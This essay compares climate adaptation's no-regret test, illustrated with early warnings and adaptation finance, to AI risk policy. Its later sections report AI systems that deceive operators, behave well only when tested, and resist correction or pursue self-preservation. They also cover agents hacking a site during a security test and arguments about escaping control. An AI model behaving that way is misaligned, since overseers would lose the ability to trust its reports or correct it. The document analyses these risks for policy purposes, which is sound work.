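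Many forecasters also lack observations. Europa Press reports that in 2025, 52% of WMO's members shared data from at least one weather station that met the standard for the global network, up from 37% in 2023. One station is very little for a country with a coast, a mountain range and several rivers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that some European countries have more stations that meet this standard than all of Africa.

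These gaps matter because a warning fails if any step in delivering it fails. Officials need to know which places are at risk, forecasters need to see the hazard coming, the message has to reach people, and they have to be able to act on it. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole system works about 66% of the time. If the message reaches people only 30% of the time and the other steps stay at 90%, that drops to about 22%. A government in that position would gain far more from using loudspeakers to reach more people than from improving its forecasts with a better radar.

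Early warning systems have improved in quality as well as coverage. According to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025), they had become 45% more comprehensive since 2015. The least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest and most vulnerable states, have made the largest gains but still have the lowest scores. Small island states have the lowest coverage. Africa added 11 countries in the latest year, bringing its coverage to 77%, above the world average.

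Countries with substantial or comprehensive early warning systems had disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with limited or moderate ones, and 3.2 times fewer people affected by disasters. Warnings alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference in the number of people affected, because a warning can get a family out of a house before a flood but can't keep the house dry. As in the Lancet Countdown's comparison, the countries with the best warnings probably differ in other ways that also reduce deaths, so warnings may not account for the whole difference in death rates. For instance, UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) finds that these countries tend to have more advanced national strategies for reducing disaster risk.

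Worldwide, disaster mortality has been falling while the number of people affected has been rising, to an average of 123 million a year between 2015 and 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 13* (2026). One would expect this if governments had adopted warnings more readily than measures that keep homes out of danger, though population growth and better record-keeping may also have contributed.

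### The money

The table compares the money available for adaptation with what developing countries will need, using UNEP's 2026 estimates as reported by Down To Earth.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| International public finance in 2024 | 28–32 |
| Developing countries' own public spending | about 50 |
| Both in 2035, if donors triple their funding | 154–189 |
| Need by 2035, before inflation | 305 |
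| Need by 2035, after inflation | 420 |

Even if donors triple their funding, as governments called for at the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, more than half of the estimated need will remain unmet. International funding grew by only about $1 billion between 2023 and 2024. allAfrica's *UNEP Warns Developing Countries Face Widening Climate Adaptation Funding Crisis* adds that private investment could close only 15% to 20% of the funding gap for publicly oriented measures.

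UNEP's estimates from different years may not be directly comparable. Its *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025) put international finance at $26 billion in 2023. Subtracting that from the latest figure of at least $28.2 billion gives more than twice the growth that UNEP reports, presumably because UNEP revised the earlier figure or counted it differently. UNEP has also changed its outlook for rich countries' 2021 agreement to double their funding to about $40 billion by 2025. In the 2025 edition, it expected them to miss that goal on existing trends, but in the 2026 edition it considers the goal still within reach, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026).

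The estimate of need also covers more than low-regret measures. Along with drainage and warning systems, it includes expensive projects that may pay off only if the climate changes a great deal. It comes partly from models and partly from the plans that countries submit, and a government that hopes for aid has a reason to submit a long list. The shortfall therefore shows that adaptation as a whole lacks money, but not how much of the cheap and useful part is unfunded.

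Early warnings seem to need only a small share of international public finance for adaptation. Guterres said that the UN's campaign to extend them to everyone had mobilised some $2 billion since 2022, and that around 160 countries were receiving support. Over four years, that is about $500 million a year, or less than 2% of such finance. "Anticipatory action", in which aid agencies release money when a forecast crosses an agreed level instead of waiting for the disaster, also seems to need relatively little. In 2025 such schemes reached 9.6 million people with $119.9 million, or about $12.50 each.

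Donors could expand programmes of this size considerably by redirecting a few per cent of what they already spend. The global shortage of money is only part of the reason a third of countries have no warning system. It also matters who controls the money and what they spend it on. Funding for the least developed countries and small island states has fallen since 2022, although they have the largest gaps in their warning systems.

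### Which measures count as adopted?

Most countries have adopted the basics of disaster preparation. According to UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025*, every country has some institution for managing disaster risk, and over 70% have a national strategy for reducing it. Most countries can also issue warnings of some kind.

Countries have partly adopted warnings that reach nearly everyone at risk and lead them to act, and have partly funded disaster preparation. Most countries meet only 10% to 25% of their funding needs for reducing disaster risk, according to *From Risk to Resilience*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

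Checking results has been neglected, although it is a good low-regret measure. It costs little compared with the projects themselves, and it would help a government choose better ones in any climate. Local control has also been neglected. Down To Earth reports that 29% of international public finance for adaptation between 2016 and 2023 referred to local implementation, but only 0.17% explicitly mentioned action led by local people. Only 26 of 112 costed national plans set aside money for women or excluded groups. That looks like a serious omission, given that many women in Bangladesh could not use the shelters that existed there.

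The UN counts say little about building codes, drainage or leaking pipes, so a worldwide verdict on those measures would be a guess.

### Why worthwhile measures stall

Governments have good reason to adopt no-regret measures, which are worth their cost in any future. Hallegatte, who lists them among five approaches to an uncertain climate, says that a lack of money or information, transaction costs, and legal or institutional constraints can still prevent their adoption.

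A country can lack the money even for a measure whose benefits exceed its cost, because the benefit is usually avoided damage, which a treasury can't collect as income. Suppose a warning system costs 10 million to set up and prevents damage worth 1.5 million a year, net of running costs, for 20 years. The government borrows the 10 million abroad and recovers a fifth of the prevented damage through taxes. The figures in the table are invented and are in millions a year.

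| | Loan at 1% interest | Loan at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Loan repayments | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| Gain for the country | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Gain for the treasury | −0.25 | −0.72 |

The country gains under either loan, but the treasury loses, and it loses almost three times as much at the higher rate. A finance minister already struggling to repay old debts may well refuse to borrow. This situation is common. Mail & Guardian reports that loans made up 55% of adaptation finance to developing countries in 2024, and that about half of all lending was on less favourable, commercial terms. In the example, a grant would remove the problem, and so would a tax on the households that benefit, if the government could collect it.

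Missing information blocks measures at an earlier stage. An official without river gauges or records of past floods can't estimate how much damage a warning system would prevent, and so can't show the finance ministry that it would pay for itself. The case for adaptation may therefore look weakest in places where nobody has measured the danger.

Transaction costs are the time, effort and fees needed to arrange a measure, on top of the cost of the measure itself. They are proportionally larger for small projects. Suppose an application to an international fund takes $50,000 of staff time and consultants' fees, whatever the project's size. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a $10 million embankment and 50% to the cost of a $100,000 drain. Since many low-regret measures are small, a fund can end up favouring large and riskier projects without anyone intending it. Households face the same problem.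 Most of the Michigan families who heard about free insulation never completed the application.

Low-regret measures can also be held back when their benefits are split between departments. UNEP's 2026 review calls for clearer responsibilities and better coordination between departments. Suppose wider drains would cost a city 3 million and save the roads department 1 million in repairs, the housing department 2 million in flood damage to homes, and the health department 1.5 million in treating disease. The city would save 4.5 million in total, but no department would save enough to justify paying for the drains alone. The mayor could solve this by making the departments share the bill, but someone would first have to notice that their combined savings exceed the cost.

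Delayed benefits can also discourage officials from funding adaptation. An official who funds embankment maintenance this year may have left office by the time the embankment holds back a flood. If she skips the maintenance, she can spend the money on something voters will see before the next election.

Voters may add to the problem. A flood that kills nobody because people left in time gets little news coverage, and few survivors will know that a forecasting office helped save them. But people can see the government handing out food and money after a disaster. If voters reward relief more than preparation, an elected leader can lose votes by funding preparation, even when it is a better use of public money.

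Measures are also harder to adopt when their benefits are spread across many people and their losses fall on a few. Suppose a council wants to stop building on a flood plain. The ban would save each of 100,000 taxpayers 50 in future rescue and repair costs, or 5 million altogether, and cost one developer 3 million. The developer would hire a lawyer to fight the ban, but hardly any of the taxpayers would attend a planning meeting to save 50.

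Governments' failure to cut air pollution is a much larger example, and a lack of public money can't explain it. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the World Health Organization urged governments to adopt six measures that it said could save 1.6 million lives a year. They include heatwave warnings and more resilient water services. By far the largest benefit, 1.2 million lives, would come from making the price of fossil fuels reflect the harm they do to health. This is more a way to reduce pollution and emissions than a form of adaptation. It would also raise $5.4 trillion a year in tax. But governments would have to answer to everyone whose fuel became more expensive, including poor families, unless they used some of the revenue to compensate them.

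### Barriers or hidden costs?

A sceptic could argue from the same record that governments may reject these measures because supporters understate the cost of staff, land, legal disputes and maintenance, as well as the demands on ministers' time. If so, the measures were never no-regret, and their rejection is not a puzzle. Economists have long made the same objection to claims of free energy savings, and the Michigan trial showed that it can be right.

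The right response depends on which explanation is correct. The government should remove a barrier that is blocking a worthwhile measure, but if the measure costs more than it is worth, removing the barrier will only lead people to waste money.

A cost counts against a measure if it falls on society, but is only a barrier if it falls just on the person making the decision. The drains are still worth 4.5 million to the city however little each department cares about the others' savings, so the split budget is a barrier. The minister's lost votes are a barrier too. If the drains needed another 2 million of maintenance that nobody had counted, however, they would be a bad project.

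Transaction costs are a barrier to the extent that a government can cheaply remove them, and the rest are a true cost of the measure. Suppose a measure is worth 10 to a town after construction costs, but arranging it takes officials' time worth 12. Under those conditions, the town is right not to adopt it. The national government could then write a standard contract, at a cost of 1 per town, that reduces the officials' time to 4. The measure would now be worth a net 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 to adopt.

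The countries that lack good disaster warnings are often those with most to gain from them, which favours the barrier explanation. If governments declined warnings because the benefit was too small, the gaps should be in countries with few disasters, but they are mostly elsewhere. Guterres said the gaps were widest in the least developed countries, small island states and countries affected by conflict. The UN Statistics Division finds that, relative to population, disasters affect the first two groups far more than the global average. The least developed countries alone accounted for 28.7% of disaster deaths between 2015 and 2024.

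But costs also differ between countries, and small islands probably do face higher costs per person. If a forecasting office costs $2 million a year regardless of population, it costs four cents a head in a country of 50 million and $40 a head on an island of 50,000. Some islands may therefore be right not to build a full national system, but they can still share one. For example, in July 2025 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first alerts less than ten minutes after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, allAfrica reports. Ecuador evacuated more than 2,300 people in the Galápagos Islands hours before the waves arrived. A regional centre removes much of the fixed cost for each country, which suggests that the lack of such arrangements is a barrier.

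Another test is to remove an obstacle and see whether people adopt the measure. African governments reported 11 new warning systems in one year, during a campaign that offered money and technical help, which suggests the systems were worth having. The evidence would be stronger if governments had not been reporting on themselves and had paid more of the cost, since almost anyone will accept a free measure, even a useless one. A better experiment would offer different districts different subsidies, then check which of them still ran and repaired their systems after the subsidies ended. If most did so with their own money, the obstacle was probably a shortage of start-up funds. If most let the systems decay, the running costs may have been higher than the benefits, or the districts may have been too poor to pay them.

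The most direct evidence comes from recording, over several years, what a measure achieves and everything people spend on it, including their time. This is expensive, and the progress reports under the Paris Agreement suggest that governments seldom do it.

On the evidence so far, barriers to adoption seem the better explanation for missing flood and storm warnings, because warnings would probably bring large benefits at small cost, and the gaps are greatest where the danger is greatest. For home insulation, hidden costs and exaggerated savings explain more of the low uptake than barriers do. If nobody has adopted a supposedly no-regret measure, a planner should therefore recheck its costs before blaming politics.

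### What came before adoption

Adoption often followed a disaster, as it did with Bangladesh's cyclone volunteers and France's heat plan. A disaster provides information that no forecast can match, and for a while afterward politicians can spend money on prevention without being penalized for it.

It is easy to exaggerate how often disasters lead to reform, because people remember the ones that did and forget the others. UNEP identified 2,339 significant climate-related events between 2020 and 2025, around 70% of them in low- and middle-income countries. If a disaster were enough, hardly any country would still lack a warning system. Bangladesh still had too few usable shelters in 1991, two decades after the worst cyclone in its history. Disasters seem to help most where some institution is ready to use the attention they bring before it fades.

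Laws and public commitments can supply some of that pressure without a disaster. UNEP's 2026 review points to progress through climate framework laws, which make named bodies responsible for the work, and through better coordination across government. The spread of warning systems since 2015 coincided with regular international reporting on them and, since 2022, with a UN campaign to protect everyone by the end of 2027. Publishing a yearly count of countries with warning systems gives governments some reason to want to be included. It also gives them a reason to report systems that barely work, so the quality scores are more useful than the total.

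Dedicated funds protect money from other ministries, but the people who run them still have to choose the right projects, and their record is mixed. In 2021 Kenya launched a programme to pay for climate projects chosen by communities, so that small projects could get money without each having to approach an international fund. By mid-2026 it had supported more than 1,775 investments in 45 counties, and communities had completed 1,237 of them, or about 70%. Completion doesn't prove that the projects reduced harm, but it is more than most countries can report. Bangladesh put at least $400 million into its Climate Change Trust Fund between 2010 and 2017–18, but only $180 million was for adaptation.

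Anticipatory action combines several of these conditions. Before the storm season, an aid agency and a government agree which forecast will trigger action, what each will do and where the money will come from, so nobody has to argue for the spending while a storm approaches. The number of active schemes rose from 154 to 262 in 2025, across 75 countries. In February 2026 the Malagasy Red Cross carried out part of such a plan before Tropical Cyclone Gezani reached Madagascar, and between 80,000 and 100,000 people received warnings and help to evacuate.

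Most of this depends on outside money, however. The $2 billion mobilised for warnings since 2022 averages about $12.5 million per supported country, or roughly $3 million a year. Guterres has asked governments to make early warnings a permanent public service, which would mean paying forecasters and replacing broken gauges every year, even after a long run without a serious flood.

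## Does the no-regret test still work when the threat itself is disputed, as with AI?

The no-regret test still works when experts dispute the threat itself, but fewer measures pass it and the forecasts behind it are weaker. Planners who argue about flood warnings at least agree on what a flood is and how it kills people, while experts on artificial intelligence agree on less. Some worry mainly about criminals with better tools, and others about AI systems that people can no longer control. Still others expect the worst harm to come from the ordinary use of AI by companies and governments.

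A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what route and with what means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI policy at Princeton University, discuss four broad kinds in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025):

- **Misuse:** people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to write phishing emails that trick staff into giving away passwords.
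- **Misalignment:** a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and in the worst case people can't correct it.
- **Accidents:** a system built and used for harmless purposes fails, as when a self-driving car hits someone.
- **Wider social harm:** people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and the result is mass job losses, surveillance or a concentration of power.

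All four could happen at once, so the dispute is about which deserve attention and whether some are real. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, forecasts that AI will transform the world within a decade. The two sides set out these expectations together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever reach a consensus, because the camps differ in their worldviews and in what they count as evidence. This is deep uncertainty, because the camps disagree about how to model AI's effects as well as about the probabilities.

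### Two findings about biological weapons

Some apparent disagreements disappear once the threat model is specific enough. Two 2026 results on whether AI helps people make biological weapons are a good example.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody received instructions for the experiments. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it.

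The AI models may still have helped. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those who didn't, though that difference could be chance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from a 26% fall to a 2.6-fold rise. The researchers had expected success rates of 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

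Four months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gave a more worrying assessment. A model reaches Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches "CB-2" if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models had, and that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

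| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Novices working alone | Mainly specialists, some in small teams |
| AI models | Mid-2025, from three companies | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Plans, designs and computer-based tests |
| Measure of success | Samples that met a fixed standard | Expert ratings and test scores |

The two results are compatible because they concern different people using different models for different work. An expert can often tell when an AI model's answer is wrong, while a novice may follow it. The models in the trial frequently recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped most on scientific tasks when the user already had expertise. Such a tool can help a professional a lot even if it adds little to a beginner's chances of success.

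The results come closest to conflicting over CB-1, since most of the trial's participants were undergraduates. But Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, acknowledging that nobody could be fully confident whether people like them could build a weapon. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures to estimate "worst-case frontier risk", partly because AI models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

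Neither result is strong evidence. The trial was small for what it was meant to detect, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in one exercise with only five teams of three. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

A planner should therefore treat novices and well-resourced teams as separate threat models. A filter on a chatbot's answers may stop a novice but do little against a state that steals the model, and Anthropic thinks a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of doing so. Testing the filter against "biological misuse" in general will miss this difference between attackers.

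### The case for borrowing from climate planning

Researchers developed robust decision making for people who disagree about models but might still agree on what to do. Analysts applying it to AI would look for a measure that someone worried about criminals and someone worried about uncontrollable systems would both fund, for different reasons.

People who disagree about the threat do sometimes agree on policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, but its writer thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down the West's defences. The abstract of the two camps' joint article also reports substantial agreement on near-term policy priorities. This is encouraging, but the agreement covers only the period before AI becomes much more capable, which they disagree about least.

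*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement on goals instead. It argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible. Goals this broad are easier to accept, but a government can't tell from them which measure to fund.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, draw the parallel with climate policy explicitly. Measures that change which AI capabilities developers create, or who gets access to them, correspond to mitigation. Adaptation takes the spread of those capabilities as given and reduces the harm they do. It can act at three points, which the paper illustrates with a phishing attack on a company:

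- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company keeps its employees' names and contact details off the internet.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. Staff learn to recognise fake messages, and only a few can open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attack. The company stores some false documents among the real ones, so the thief can't rely on what he has stolen.

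The case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of building AI systems. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups, including smaller ones, can afford to build a given capability, governments will find it harder to control its development.

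One objection is that AI is easier to control at its source than carbon dioxide. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate advocate, points out that climate policy has to deal with billions of emitters, whereas only a handful of companies lead AI development, at least for now. This objection can hold for the newest capabilities, which a few companies control, while adaptation is best suited to older capabilities, which spread to everyone else.

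Bernardi and colleagues start their planning from a threat model and list possible measures against three threats: election manipulation, attacks on critical infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. They make no claim about how likely these threats are or whether the measures are worthwhile. Their framework therefore produces candidate measures, but somebody would still have to apply the no-regret test to them.

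Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defences work against several threats. An email filter can block a phishing message whether a criminal, a criminal's chatbot or a misaligned system wrote it. They call this strategy resilience, and apply it to biological attacks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can target those needs now, for example by screening orders to companies that make synthetic DNA. Such steps, they write, "help regardless of whether biorisks are from AI". The IPCC defines no-regret measures in almost the same way, with climate change in place of AI.

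Their programme isn't entirely no-regret, however. A summary in the Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides their measures into four kinds. One kind helps whatever course AI takes, but another relies on their own threat model, which assumes that AI will remain under human control.

### Each new threat model can only shorten the list

Let *M* be the set of futures in which a no-regret measure must at least break even. Adding a threat model to *M* adds a condition and removes none. In symbols,

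if *M* ⊆ *M′*, every measure that passes under *M′* also passes under *M*.

Adding threat models, like adding climate futures, can therefore only shorten the list of approved measures or leave it unchanged. But climate futures often lie along a scale, such as more or less rain, so a planner who has tested a dam at both ends has usually learned something about the middle. Threat models don't lie along such a scale. A measure that works well against fraud and faulty software may still do harm if the danger is a system that deceives its operators.

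The invented figures below, in millions, show which measures drop out.

| Measure | No serious AI threat | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for hospitals | +2 | +9 | +6 |
| Filters on dangerous requests to chatbots | −1 | +8 | −1 |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour in AI | −1 | −1 | +30 |
| An AI that repairs hospital software unsupervised | +3 | +10 | −40 |

The filters and the tests fail in the first column, before anyone argues about threat models, because they cost money and have no other use. Only the unsupervised repair system passes at first and then fails when the planner adds misalignment. A measure that already pays for itself can still pass if it is useless against a new threat, and normally fails only if it does harm under that threat.

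One exception is a future in which catastrophe comes before a measure has recovered its cost. If hospital backups cost 10 million and save 2 million a year, they break even after five years. If an AI catastrophe ends normal life after three years, they have lost 4 million. Taken literally, the test would then reject almost every long-term investment, including schools. A planner can reasonably disregard that loss, because the only better use of the money in that future would have been to prevent the catastrophe. But people who expect a catastrophe soon still have a reason to spend on prevention instead, even when the backups would be worthwhile in every other future.

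The test also ignores probabilities, so a far-fetched threat model can rule out a measure as easily as a likely one. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat risks differently if they are "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects putting some risks in this category and then giving them lower priority.

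The AI Futures Project seems right that a risk can justify precautions today even if it may turn out to be zero, as a 2% chance of an asteroid strike would. But someone still has to decide which threat models are plausible enough to include, and the two camps would choose different ones.

### Measures that help against one threat and worsen another

Narayanan and Kapoor warn policymakers that defences against one set of risks might worsen the other. The clearest case is the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and cheaply remove many of its safeguards.

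Bernardi and colleagues list several benefits of openly releasing AI models: it encourages innovation, spreads decision-making power and lets outsiders examine the models. But people have already used open models to make fake intimate images of real people and sexual images of children. Someone who mainly fears bioterrorism will probably consider open release a net harm, while someone who mainly fears that a few companies or governments will control AI will consider it a net benefit. They would reach the opposite conclusions about restricting release, so neither policy passes the no-regret test if it has to hold under both threat models.

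Climate measures can also turn from beneficial to harmful, as the dam in Ghana may if rainfall drops. But the dam's planners can monitor rainfall and delay construction, whereas nobody can recall a released AI model once people have copied it, which favours delaying release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that delay achieves very little, because the models open to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, a delay is worthwhile only if hospitals, power companies and others use those months to prepare.

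Using AI for defence, which both Bernardi and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is a less obvious case. If the danger is misuse, an AI that finds and fixes flaws in a hospital's software faster than attackers can exploit them is very useful. But Anthropic's threat model for misalignment begins with AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and a hospital creates those conditions when it gives an AI control of its network.

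Here the planner can assess the parts separately, as the town did with its sea wall. The AI could look for flaws while a person approves each repair. This keeps much of the benefit and removes some of the danger, but slower repairs would give attackers more time.

### Opponents who respond

Unlike a storm, an attacker looks for gaps in a defence. A hospital network might have ten equally exposed entry points and losses of 100 a year, with each point costing 2 to secure. If the hospital secures nine of them, it spends 18. When the losses come from random faults, this prevents 90, for a net gain of 72. When they come from an attacker who tries every entry point, he uses the tenth, and the hospital has spent 18 without reducing its losses.

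For threats of this kind, the net benefit in the test has to be what remains after the opponent has responded. A cautious planner could use the worst response available:

NB(a, s) = min over *r* of NB(a, s, r)

where *r* is anything the opponent could do about measure *a*. Forecasts from past attacks will tend to overstate the benefit, because the attackers in those records had not yet seen the new defence.

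People also respond in ways that help the defender. Bernardi and colleagues include the threat of punishment among their avoidance measures, which can deter people but not storms. If finding the tenth door takes more effort than the hospital's data is worth, the attacker will give up, and the nine locks will have prevented nearly all the losses. But he may attack the hospital next door instead, in which case society gains less than the first hospital does.

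Defenders can improve as well. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers, programs that search software for flaws, have for years worked at a scale no human could match, and have been free to download. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

This is a fair precedent, but defenders can have a bad few years even if the long-run balance is reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also note that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new technology. Hospitals and schools do have to wait, so the slow spread of AI that makes the two optimistic about jobs could leave these defenders behind the attackers.

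A misaligned AI might also behave well only while someone is testing it, whereas a river gauge gives the same reading whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. This makes good test results harder to trust, though it isn't evidence that the model was hiding bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and think developers have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

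### No weather records for AI

AI planners have nothing comparable to the river records and climate models that the Colorado River team could use to build its futures. According to Bernardi and colleagues, AI often contributes to harm in indirect and unpredictable ways, far more so than greenhouse gases or smoking. The climate models gave conflicting projections of Ghana's rainfall, but they all applied the same physics. There is no accepted model of how a more capable AI would behave or how society would react to it.

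For misalignment, the evidence is especially thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead people to lose control of AI, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. It rated the evidence "weakly plausible", a judgment of its quality and direction rather than an estimate of probability. Many of the warning signs came from artificial settings, and no study did well on whether its results would hold in real use.

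Better studies may not solve this. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers can't responsibly create realistic conditions for the most dangerous properties, so strong evidence may be out of reach even if the danger is real. Planners who accept only well-evidenced threat models would then exclude loss of control for reasons that have little to do with its likelihood. But if they accept any threat that researchers can't safely test, they can't screen out bad ideas. Uuk and colleagues recommend investing in better evaluation without diverting resources from risks with stronger evidence, which seems a sensible compromise. They add that some tests, such as those for persuasion, also provide information about misuse.

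Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly, whereas a flood record from the 1980s still helps engineers today. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released newer models by the time its results came out in February 2026. Uuk and colleagues likewise assessed systems from no later than mid-2025. Even a real incident can leave people arguing over which threat model it supports. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. Many people took this as a warning about autonomous systems, while others stressed that the testers had deliberately switched off the guardrails.

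Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare AI with an epidemic. Closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve nothing by the time they are sure. They recommend acting early and revising rules as information arrives, an approach they take partly from climate policy. This works if a government does revise its rules, but if it can't, an early mistake may last for years.

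### Would any defence hold against a far more capable AI?

Every defence assumes some limit on what the attacker can do. The AI Futures Project thinks AI may soon exceed such limits. It expects that within two to ten years each generation of AI systems will begin helping to build a better one, until no argument of the form "well it can't possibly do this" holds. On this view, a firewall or a DNA screening scheme would be far too weak to stop such a system. The group also rejects the claim that people can keep AI safe through control alone, without making sure its goals match theirs.

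Some people who are less certain about the future support part of this objection. Uuk and colleagues note that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. Bernardi and colleagues accept that losing control to misaligned AI could be an existential catastrophe, and their remedies, such as removing a harmful AI from its role, work only if somebody still has the power to carry them out.

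Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody will hand such power to an untested system. If a robot ignored traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, people would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Companies and regulators also place several layers of checks around important decisions. A deceptive system could pass the early tests on purpose, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers will get better at detecting deception as AI improves.

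These replies may be correct, but they are reasons to think that a hostile and vastly more capable AI won't arise or won't go unnoticed, not evidence that society's defences would hold if it did. The AI Futures Project has the better argument on that narrower question, though the argument depends on the group's forecasts of rapid self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

No-regret measures still make sense despite this objection, because a backup system that is useless against a superintelligence still protects a hospital from ordinary thieves. It may also help before superintelligence arrives. *AI 2027* forecasts continuous progress, though very fast once AI automates AI research. There would then be some period, perhaps a short one, in which AI systems were dangerous but people could still stop them.

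The main danger is that defences could lead governments to neglect prevention, as a levee can encourage people to build on a flood plain. Suppose better cybersecurity saves $10 billion a year, but the government then feels safe enough to drop a rule that lowered the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Dropping the rule adds $20 billion to the average annual loss, twice what the cybersecurity saves. The cybersecurity is still worth buying, but dropping the rule is a mistake.

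There was little sign of this kind of displacement when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026, because the American government had done so little of either. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame this partly on the number of agencies and legislators who would have to cooperate, and suspect that the need for cooperation makes restrictions on AI companies more tempting, since a president can impose those alone.

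## Which measures against AI risk pass the test?

Basic software security and the reporting of AI incidents come closest to passing the no-regret test, because thieves attack computers whatever happens with AI. Detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling a modest number of respirators look like good low-regret measures, since natural epidemics will continue. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does almost nothing against natural disease, so it helps only if somebody tries to make a biological weapon. All these measures are hardest to justify as defenses against a misaligned AI that can change its plans.

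For each measure, a planner needs to know what it costs, how much it helps if no AI catastrophe ever comes, how much it helps against people who misuse AI and against a misaligned AI, and under what conditions it fails. A measure can be useful even without an AI catastrophe because influenza and fraud will still occur, just as storms would still occur if the climate didn't change.

### Detecting outbreaks early

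Many of the cost estimates for biosecurity, or protection against dangerous organisms, come from people who want the measures funded. *The Four Pillars* sets out a plan from the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. It begins with an objection to the usual approach, in which governments list the most dangerous viruses and bacteria and develop a vaccine or drug for each. This approach works well against natural disease, but an attacker can choose an organism that isn't on the list or alter one that is. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, engineered a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotic.

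The plan therefore relies on the fact that any pathogen must enter a human body to cause harm and must spread widely to cause a catastrophe, and that spread gives people a chance to detect it.

Doctors usually discover a new disease only after patients fall ill, which can be too late. People with HIV typically have no severe symptoms for eight to ten years, and the virus spread for decades before scientists identified it in the 1980s. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone knew it was dangerous. One way to find such a disease sooner is metagenomic sequencing. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known germ, so it can detect organisms that nobody was looking for.

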